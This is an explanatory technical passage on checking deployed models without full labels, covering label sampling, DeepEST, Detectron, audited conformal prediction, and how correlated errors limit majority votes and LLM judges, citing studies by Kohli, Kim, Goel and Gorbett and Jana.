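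### Labelling a small sample at fixed intervals

When a pseudo-oracle decides when to request human labels, the failures it misses don't trigger a request. Human labels would have revealed the switch in the SelfChecker run immediately, but the procedure included them only after SelfChecker had detected a drop. An operator can avoid this dependence by having people label a small random sample in every cycle, whatever the pseudo-oracle predicts.

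For a random sample of *n* inputs and a true accuracy *a*, the variance of the estimated accuracy is

*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*.

With 100 labels, the standard error, which is the square root of the variance, is 3.5 percentage points at an accuracy of 0.86 and 4.6 points at 0.70. The fall in DAIC was 16 points, several times larger than either. Suppose the operator orders a larger investigation whenever the reader misreads at least 21 of the 100 digits. This happens by chance in about 3.6% of cycles at an accuracy of 0.86, but in 98.4% of cycles at 0.70. So 100 labels are almost certain to reveal the fall in the first cycle after the switch, whichever two digits the experimenters switched.

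In DAIC's first three cycles, this would have used 300 labels without leading to any change. Small drops also take many more labels to detect. If accuracy fell from 0.86 to 0.81, the same rule would detect the drop in only about a third of cycles. Detecting such a drop 95% of the time, with unnecessary investigations in 5% of cycles, takes about 590 labels.

An operator who wants to hold back doubtful answers still needs the pseudo-oracle. It can run alongside the random sample, and either one can trigger the larger round of labelling. The sample also provides a check on the pseudo-oracle. In DAIC's cycle 4, the classifier would have misread about 30 of 100 digits chosen at random for labelling, and SelfChecker would have passed more than half of those errors on average.

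### Choosing inputs that are likely to be wrong

A random sample of an accurate classifier's outputs consists mostly of correct answers, which add little to the next round of training. In *Operation is the hardest teacher*, Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021) therefore developed DeepEST, a sampling method that favours inputs the network has probably misclassified. DeepEST estimates this from the network's confidence, the input's distance from the training data in the network's internal features, or both.

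DeepEST picks the first input at random. After that, it picks by weight with probability *r* and at random otherwise. The probability of picking a particular input next is

*q* = *r* × *w* / *W* + (1 − *r*) / *M*,

where *w* is the input's weight, *W* is the total weight of all inputs that nobody has labelled yet, and *M* is the number of those inputs. The weights depend on the sample so far. When it includes an input that looks suspicious enough, DeepEST gives more weight to other suspicious inputs, so that it can follow clusters of mistakes. The random picks keep it from getting stuck in an unproductive cluster. The original experiments used *r* = 0.8, and DAIC used 0.5.

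A sample chosen this way contains too many mistakes, so DeepEST has to correct the estimate. If there are *N* inputs, a mistake that had probability *q* of being picked counts as 1 / (*N* × *q*) mistakes. For example, a mistake four times as likely to be picked as in random sampling counts as a quarter of a mistake.

Suppose the digit reader classifies 1,000 digits, 200 of them with low confidence. It misreads 100 of those 200 and 40 of the other 800, so its accuracy is 86%. A simplified version of the method has people label 80 of the low-confidence digits and 20 of the others. On average, they find 40 mistakes in the first group and one in the second, while a random sample of 100 digits would contain 14. Low-confidence digits were four times as likely to be picked as in random sampling, and the others a quarter as likely, so the method divides the first count by 4 and multiplies the second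 by 4. The corrected count is 40 / 4 + 1 × 4 = 14 mistakes per 100 digits, which gives the right accuracy.

The method's weakness is that a single confident mistake counts as four. Suppose a label switch makes another 160 of the confident answers wrong, which lowers the accuracy to 70%. The estimate is still right on average, but it depends heavily on how many of these mistakes are among the 20 or so confident answers that are labelled. Its standard error is about 8.6 points, compared with 4.6 for a random sample of the same size.

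Guerriero found the same reversal in his thesis. He compared random sampling with the version of DeepEST that combines confidence and distance, using network C, 200 labels and 30 repetitions. The table shows the typical error of the accuracy estimate (the square root of the reported mean squared error) and the average number of mistakes in the sample.

| Labels switched in the training data | Random: typical error | Random: mistakes found | DeepEST: typical error | DeepEST: mistakes found |
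|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 points | 13.5 | 1.2 points | 48.3 |
| 2 and 7 | 2.9 points | 50.9 | 5.5 points | 76.8 |
| 5 and 6 | 3.2 points | 48.0 | 5.4 points | 73.3 |
| 6 and 8 | 2.6 points | 49.2 | 6.7 points | 72.9 |

Without a switch, DeepEST estimated the accuracy better than random sampling and found more than three times as many mistakes. After each switch, DeepEST still found more mistakes, but random sampling estimated the accuracy better. Random sampling worked as well when 6 and 8 were switched as it did for the other pairs, although no domain rule had detected that switch.

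A third method, cross-entropy sampling, picks a sample that resembles the whole collection in the network's last hidden layer. It had the smallest errors after all three switches, between 1.9 and 2.5 points. But on one CIFAR100 network without any switch, its error was about 9 points, compared with 3 for random sampling. Guerriero notes that simple random sampling performed well across networks and datasets.

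These results suggest using a random sample to decide whether something has changed and a weighted sample to collect examples for retraining. DAIC used DeepEST for both. Its estimates were close to the actual accuracy, but it picked half of its inputs at random and labelled 500 of 1,000. In *DeepSample*, Guerriero and colleagues later compared eight sampling methods, five of them new.

### Comparison models with newer training data

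The panel can also include human labels. Using existing models from another organization requires no new labels, but those models can't detect changes that happened after they were trained. Detecting those changes requires comparison models trained on recently labelled inputs.

A digit reader trained on 1,000 pictures was about 86% accurate in DAIC. Suppose the labels for 2s and 7s were switched in the original training data, and people label 2,000 new digits to train two new comparison models on 1,000 each. If the new models err independently, both are right on 0.86², or 74%, of 2s and 7s, so the vote would catch about three quarters of the deployed reader's mistakes on those digits. If only one of the two old comparison models were replaced, the vote would catch almost none of these mistakes, because the other would still agree with the deployed reader.

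With 2,000 new labels, it is usually simpler to retrain the deployed model, as the DAIC team did with 1,500. New comparison models are more useful when retraining isn't possible, for example because the company bought its digit reader and can't change it.

### Critics trained to disagree

The critics described earlier need no labels for the new inputs. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, used them to build a test called Detectron, which decides whether a batch of new inputs has changed in a way that may harm the deployed model's accuracy. It works as follows:

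1. Train critics to give the right labels on the old training data and to contradict the deployed model on as many of the new inputs as possible.
2. Train another set of critics in the same way, but have them contradict the deployed model on fresh inputs from the old setting.
3. Raise an alarm if the critics in step 1 contradict the deployed model on a significantly larger share of their inputs than those in step 2.

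The old training data should leave the critics little room to disagree with the classifier about familiar inputs but a lot of room to disagree about unfamiliar ones. To keep the critics from neglecting the old data, each disagreement on ten new inputs counts 1/11 as much as labeling one old example correctly, so all ten together count for less than one old example. Each additional critic concentrates on the new inputs where no earlier critic has disagreed with the classifier.

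Ginsberg and colleagues found that Detectron outperformed existing tests on images and tables of data, especially when given as few as ten new inputs. They cite an earlier method that needed about 200 images to detect changes such as cropping or rotation.

The flaw Marchant and colleagues found in 2025 is in how Detectron rewards disagreement when there are more than two labels. Detectron trains the critic to spread its probability evenly over all the labels except the deployed model's. Suppose there are ten labels, old and new inputs have equal weight, and a certain kind of picture is three times as common among the new inputs as among the old. The critic should disagree with the deployed model about these pictures, but its training leads it to give 25% to the deployed model's label and split the other 75% evenly over the remaining nine, at about 8% each. The deployed model's label still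 has the highest probability, so the critic agrees.

Marchant and colleagues' replacement penalizes only the probability the critic gives to the deployed model's label, so the critic can put the whole 75% on one other label. They tested it on records of heart patients with five levels of disease severity, using decision trees as critics. The table shows the AUC for telling shifted batches from unshifted ones.

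| New inputs in the batch | Original Detectron | With the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

The replacement helps most with small batches, where Detectron has the greatest advantage over other tests.

Detectron needs the old labelled training data and has to train new critics for every batch. It tests the batch as a whole, so it can't identify the misread forms. An alarm also doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen, since the deployed model may be right about the inputs on which the critics disagree with it. Most importantly, Ginsberg and colleagues state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift identifiable without labels, so Detectron would miss DAIC's switch of 2 and 7, with or without the correction.

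### A model that predicts the deployed model's mistakes

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labelled sample from the new setting to train an audit model, which estimates the probability that the deployed model's answer is right. This is simpler than learning the whole classification task, so it can need fewer labels. The audit model can use the original input, the deployed model's probabilities and the disagreement within an ensemble, so its inputs could also include the votes of a majority oracle.

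Zhou and colleagues combine the audit model with conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible labels instead of a single one. With 99 labelled inputs and a target of 90%, standard conformal prediction works like this:

1. For each labelled input, calculate a score for how poorly the right label fits the model's probabilities.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the limit.
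3. For a new input, include every label whose score is no higher than the limit.

The set then has at least a 90% chance of containing the right label, even if the model is poor, provided that the labelled inputs and the new ones come from the same setting. But this is an average over all inputs. If 10% of them are unfamiliar, the method could reach its target by always including the right label for the familiar inputs and never for the unfamiliar ones.

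The audit model helps to identify the unfamiliar inputs. Zhou and colleagues split the labelled sample in two, train the audit model on one part and use the other to calculate the limit. With two classes, they use the audit model's estimate directly as the probability of the network's answer. If a network answers "tumour" and the audit model estimates a 30% chance that this is right, "tumour" gets a probability of 30% and "no tumour" 70%. Another version calculates the limits so that the sets meet the target both for answers that the audit model rates as reliable and for those it rates as unreliable.

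They tested this on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals. The network had trained on images from one hospital, and 10% of the new images came from another. With 200 to 2,000 labelled images, all the methods reached the 90% target on average, but standard conformal prediction fell well short on the images where the network was unreliable. The audited versions did better on those images without making the sets much larger overall. Retraining the network on the same labels produced larger sets that didn't distinguish well between reliable and unreliable cases.

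Because the audit model learns from new labels, it could in principle detect a switch that domain rules and critics miss. If 100 of 200 random digits were used to train the audit model, about 20 of those 100 would be 6s and 8s. After a switch, the deployed reader would misread nearly all of these 20, so the audit model could learn that the answers 6 and 8 are likely to be wrong, even without information about which forms the digits came from.

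Zhou and colleagues name the quality of the audit model as the main limitation, since a good one is hard to train when labels are very scarce and must be divided between two tasks. Rare kinds of mistakes may not appear in the sample. The audit model is also trained only on data from the setting that was sampled, so if the labels change again, it will keep accepting answers that have become wrong until people label new inputs.

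## Majority votes among language models

A company that uses a language model to answer customers' questions usually has no list of right answers to compare the replies with. It can adapt the majority oracle to replace that list in two ways. Comparison models can answer the same questions, and the check raises an alarm when most of them give a different answer from the deployed model. Or they can act as judges, reading the deployed model's answer and voting on whether it is right.

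A team that rents language models from several companies can't choose what each model learns from, as it could if it trained its own digit readers, and it can't inspect how far the models' training data overlap. Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from Writer, another company, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in a large test. On those questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

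The votes are also harder to count. A digit reader picks one of ten labels, but three language models might answer "1941", "in December 1941" and "after Pearl Harbor". A program that compares the exact text would count three different answers and might raise a false alarm. Another language model could group answers with the same meaning, but its grouping mistakes would then cause errors in the check.

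Most of the research avoids this problem by using questions with a fixed list of options. Its results may not carry over to free text, where models can do much worse. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models. The best one answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. On the free-text questions, no model averaged above 0.451 out of 1 for correctness. Two language models, one of them among the 15, graded the free-text answers by comparing them with an expert's.

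### Nine judges with two effective votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of language models provides. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences from a collection called MNLI and decided whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For every pair, 100 people had already chosen a label, and Kohli took their most common choice as the right answer.

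The judges were right on 64.4% to 71.8% of the pairs, or 67.5% on average. To measure how far their mistakes overlap, Kohli calculated the correlation *φ* for each of the 36 pairs of judges. For two judges with the same error rate *e*,

*φ* = (share of items both get wrong − *e*²) / (*e*(1 − *e*)).

The correlation between two judges' mistakes is 0 if the mistakes are independent and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. The average was 0.391. At an error rate of 32.5%, two judges with this correlation are both wrong on about 19% of items, compared with 10.6% if their mistakes were independent.

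The effective number of votes follows from a formula that Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges. The average of *k* equally correlated judgments varies by chance as much as the average of this many independent ones. For the panel, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) gives 2.18. Since the pairs weren't equally correlated, Kohli also used a method that doesn't require them to be, and got 2.16. With the same average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, effective votes.

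Kohli then simulated a panel whose judges had the same individual weaknesses but voted independently:

1. Divide the items into three groups by how much the 100 people disagreed about them.
2. For each judge and group, count how often the judge gives each label when the right one is entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. For each item, draw every judge's vote separately according to these frequencies, and take the majority.
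4. Repeat this 10,000 times and average the accuracy.

The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, but the real panel was right on only 72.0% of the items. A simpler calculation supports the simulated figure. Nine independent judges, each 67.5% accurate and with mistakes spread evenly over the two wrong labels, would be right 94.5% of the time. Three such judges would be right about 79% of the time, which is still more often than the real panel of nine.

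Kohli repeated the test with two similar collections, SNLI and AlphaNLI, and with RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two responses.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Predicted accuracy if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

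The best judge matched or beat the panel in every test, but identifying that judge requires labelled data. A team without labels might pick an average judge, and on MNLI the panel's majority vote was 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge.

Rewording the question, reversing the order of the labels, or making the models' answers more random made little difference, leaving between 2.15 and 2.18 effective votes. When Kohli had the judges reason step by step before answering, the number of effective votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. Giving more accurate judges more weight raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

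The 22-point gap doesn't show why the judges fail together. Some items may be harder for every model, which is enough to produce joint failures in Eckhardt and Lee's theory. To account for this, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them. Three groups explained only 6.8% of the gap, and ten explained 13.5%. But an item that is easy for people can be hard for language models, so these groups may not fully account for difficulty.

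Kohli also estimated the effective votes of human panels by drawing ten labels for each item from the 100 people had given it. These panels had 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence collections. Kohli drew the labels independently, so any overlap in the human errors comes from the items themselves. The models therefore share more mistakes than we would expect from the ambiguity people see in the items.

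### Agreement on wrong answers

If two models get the same question wrong but choose different answers, a check that compares their answers will flag the question. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often two models chose the same option on questions that both got wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, which covered 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, the average was 60%, compared with a third for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

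More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often. According to a regression on the Helm data, two models of average accuracy from different companies choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time when both are wrong. The rate rises to about 74% when each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Being from the same company adds only two percentage points.

Some of this agreement would occur even between models with nothing in common. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers may be closer to being right than others, and more accurate models may prefer those. Mistakes in the answer key would also produce agreement, because accurate models would choose the same correct option, which would be scored as wrong.

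The Colombian law test had 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. It is unclear how Manrique and colleagues counted questions that only one model got wrong, so this figure is hard to compare with the 60% for pairs of models on Helm. But shared mistakes clearly made the vote less accurate. The majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while a vote of independent models with the same average accuracy, 74.6%, would have been right on more than 99%.

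The vote was also less accurate than the best single model, at 90.5%, although it beat 11 of the 15 models. Manrique and colleagues note that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the models collectively know the answers. The 98.4% figure is weak evidence for this, because if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time.

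The models would have gotten some of the hardest questions wrong regardless of what their training data had in common. Two questions depended on a resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent to be in their training data. On two questions that every model got wrong, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models tended to pick a more specific option.

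### Higher scores for similar models

When a judge has no reference answer, it can accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. They measured similarity with

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

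Chance agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. Suppose two models are each 80% accurate on four-option questions. They would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 76%, CAPA is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31. The full version of CAPA uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also captures differences in confidence.

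Nine judges then marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the smaller Qwen model was less accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (41% against 51%). The effect extended beyond model families. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to it, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65.

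Kim and colleagues found a related problem when they used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The resulting scores tended to be too high for models less accurate than the judge and too low for more accurate ones. Suppose a judge is 90% accurate, the more accurate of any two models correctly answers every question that the other does, and two models that are both wrong give the same answer 60% of the time. A model that is 60% accurate would then agree with the judge on the 60% of questions that both get right and on 6% that both get wrong, for a score of 66%. A model that is 95% accurate would score only 93%.

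A more capable judge may still make these shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues analyzed more than 100 open-weight models and found that models from different developers have become more similar as they have become more capable.

### Programs written by language models

Computer programs are easier to compare than other free text. Even when two programs look very different, a tester can run both on the same input and check whether the outputs match.

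*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* used twelve language models to write programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages. The researchers discarded the 40.8% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, as engineers would reject an obviously broken version. They counted how often pairs of the remaining programs failed the same tests. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than would be expected if the programs failed independently. On edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, 71.8% did.

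Single programs had an average reliability of 0.88, and a vote of five raised this to 0.91. (Other figures in the study imply that only about 68% of the retained programs passed every test, so the averages may weight the problems differently.) The table shows the gain from voting as a share of what independent failures would allow:

| | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
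| All from the same language model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different language models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Using different language models helped most. Changing the prompt, even to ask for unconventional solutions, made little difference. The best pair of models reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 that GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached alone.

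Different failures can also have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of the programs relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values in the grid were arranged.

Stronger models had more distinctive failures in this study. This result and the seemingly contrary one from Kim and colleagues could both be true, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models that are both wrong give the same answer, while the code study measured whether two programs fail the same tests. Strong models could fail together less often and still give the same wrong answer when they do.

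### A second model as a warning signal

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model, the verifier, without having it write an answer. The verifier reads the question and the deployed model's answer, and the check records how likely each token (a word or part of a word) was according to the verifier. For an answer with *T* tokens whose probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₜ, where *t* = *T*,

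cross-model perplexity = exp(−(1/*T*) Σ ln *pᵢ*).

If the verifier gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the perplexity is 10. If it gives both a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is about 1.1. A high perplexity suggests that the answer may be wrong. Cross-model entropy measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability over all possible tokens at each position, regardless of which token the answer contains.

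Gorbett and Jana tested seven fairly small models in different pairs. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, TriviaQA has trivia questions with or without a text to consult, and GSM8K has arithmetic problems. The table shows the average AUC for telling wrong answers from right ones, where random guessing scores 0.5.

| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with text | TriviaQA without text | GSM8K |
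|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed model's own entropy | 0.595 | 0.732 | 0.779 | 0.584 |
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.727 | 0.656 | 0.750 | 0.623 |
| Cross-model entropy | 0.625 | 0.743 | 0.738 | 0.621 |

The clearest improvement was on MMLU, where cross-model perplexity had the highest AUC for 12 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA, the second model helped only slightly when there was a text to consult. Without a text, the deployed model's own entropy was the best signal.

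Letting the second model answer the question and comparing the two answers often worked better than either cross-model signal. Among pairs whose accuracies differed by more than five points, this comparison had a higher average AUC than both signals in all four tests: 0.756 on MMLU, 0.782 and 0.789 on the two versions of TriviaQA, and 0.898 on GSM8K. Its disadvantage is that the second model must generate an answer, which takes the most computation when solutions are long.

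In every pair, the verifier was at least as accurate as the deployed model, so the results may be better than they would be for two equally good models. On GSM8K, comparing answers from a small Llama model (37% accurate) with those from a larger Qwen model (90% accurate) gave an AUC of 0.985. A company that could afford to run the Qwen model on every question could use its answers instead of the Llama model's.

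Models of the same size can also help find each other's mistakes. On MMLU, OLMo-7B was 56% accurate and Qwen-7B 72%. OLMo's own entropy was about as good as guessing at finding its mistakes (AUC 0.503), but Qwen's perplexity had an AUC of 0.896. The method failed when Qwen checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA questions that came with a text. The two models were almost equally accurate, and the AUC was 0.421, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to mistakes that the verifier shares.

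### Why one extra model can help when eight add little

A comparison model can help even if it shares many of the deployed model's mistakes, as long as it doesn't share all of them. The two models in the CAPA example are each 80% accurate and agree on 76% of the questions. Suppose they are both right on 70%, both wrong with the same answer on 6%, and both wrong with different answers on 4%. Their mistakes have a correlation of (0.10 − 0.04) / (0.2 × 0.8), or 0.375, almost the same as the average in Kohli's panel.

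If the check flags every disagreement, it catches 14 of every 20 wrong answers, a detection rate of 70%, but also flags 10 of every 80 right answers, or 12.5%. This gives an AUC of about 0.79, close to what Gorbett and Jana measured when they compared answers on MMLU and TriviaQA. Only 8% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 20% of all answers.

At the same correlation, nine models would provide only 2.25 effective votes. The second model adds 0.45 of a vote and the third adds 0.26, but the last six together add only 0.54. The first comparison model therefore provides much of the benefit, and later models add mostly redundant information.

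When all nine judges in Kohli's panel agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the items, far below the average judge's error rate of 32.5%. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was wrong on 36.9%. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but agreement was much less reliable than it would be among independent judges, which would be wrong on only about 0.02% of the items where all nine agreed. If any one of the nine were the deployed model, the other eight would have agreed with its wrong answer on 29 of the 1,000 items.

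The two lines of research also use different standards. Kohli and Manrique and colleagues asked whether a vote gives better answers than the best model. Gorbett and Jana asked whether one model can help find another's mistakes. A check can meet the second standard without meeting the first because it only has to flag doubtful answers, not correct them.

### Overlapping training data as a possible cause

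None of these studies is known to have directly varied how much the models' training data overlapped. Kim and colleagues compared models by company, architecture, size and accuracy, none of which shows how many training documents the models share. Gorbett and Jana suggest that diverse training explains their results on MMLU, but models from different families also differ in design and in how their developers refined them after initial training.

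In Kohli's panel, models from the same company were only slightly more correlated than models from different companies. The correlation was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 for models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between two models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This could be because all the companies train on much the same text, or because the same items are hard for the models for other reasons.

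*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and decision models, a different kind of automatic judge. The study's data can't separate the possible causes, which include shared training, overly literal reading, grading conventions that the instructions leave out, and a reluctance to give the highest grades.

A direct test would be to train copies of one language model on collections that share none, half or all of their documents, and count how often the copies make the same mistakes. Nikolaou ran a similar comparison of training samples with small classifiers, but repeating it with large language models would be very expensive.

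A team can measure the correlation between its models without knowing what causes it. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes became stable after about 200 to 300 labelled items. Kohli recommends caution when there are fewer than half as many effective votes as judges, but whether a panel passes this threshold depends partly on its size. At a correlation of 0.391, three judges have 1.68 effective votes and pass, while four have 1.84 and fail, even though the fourth judge adds some information.
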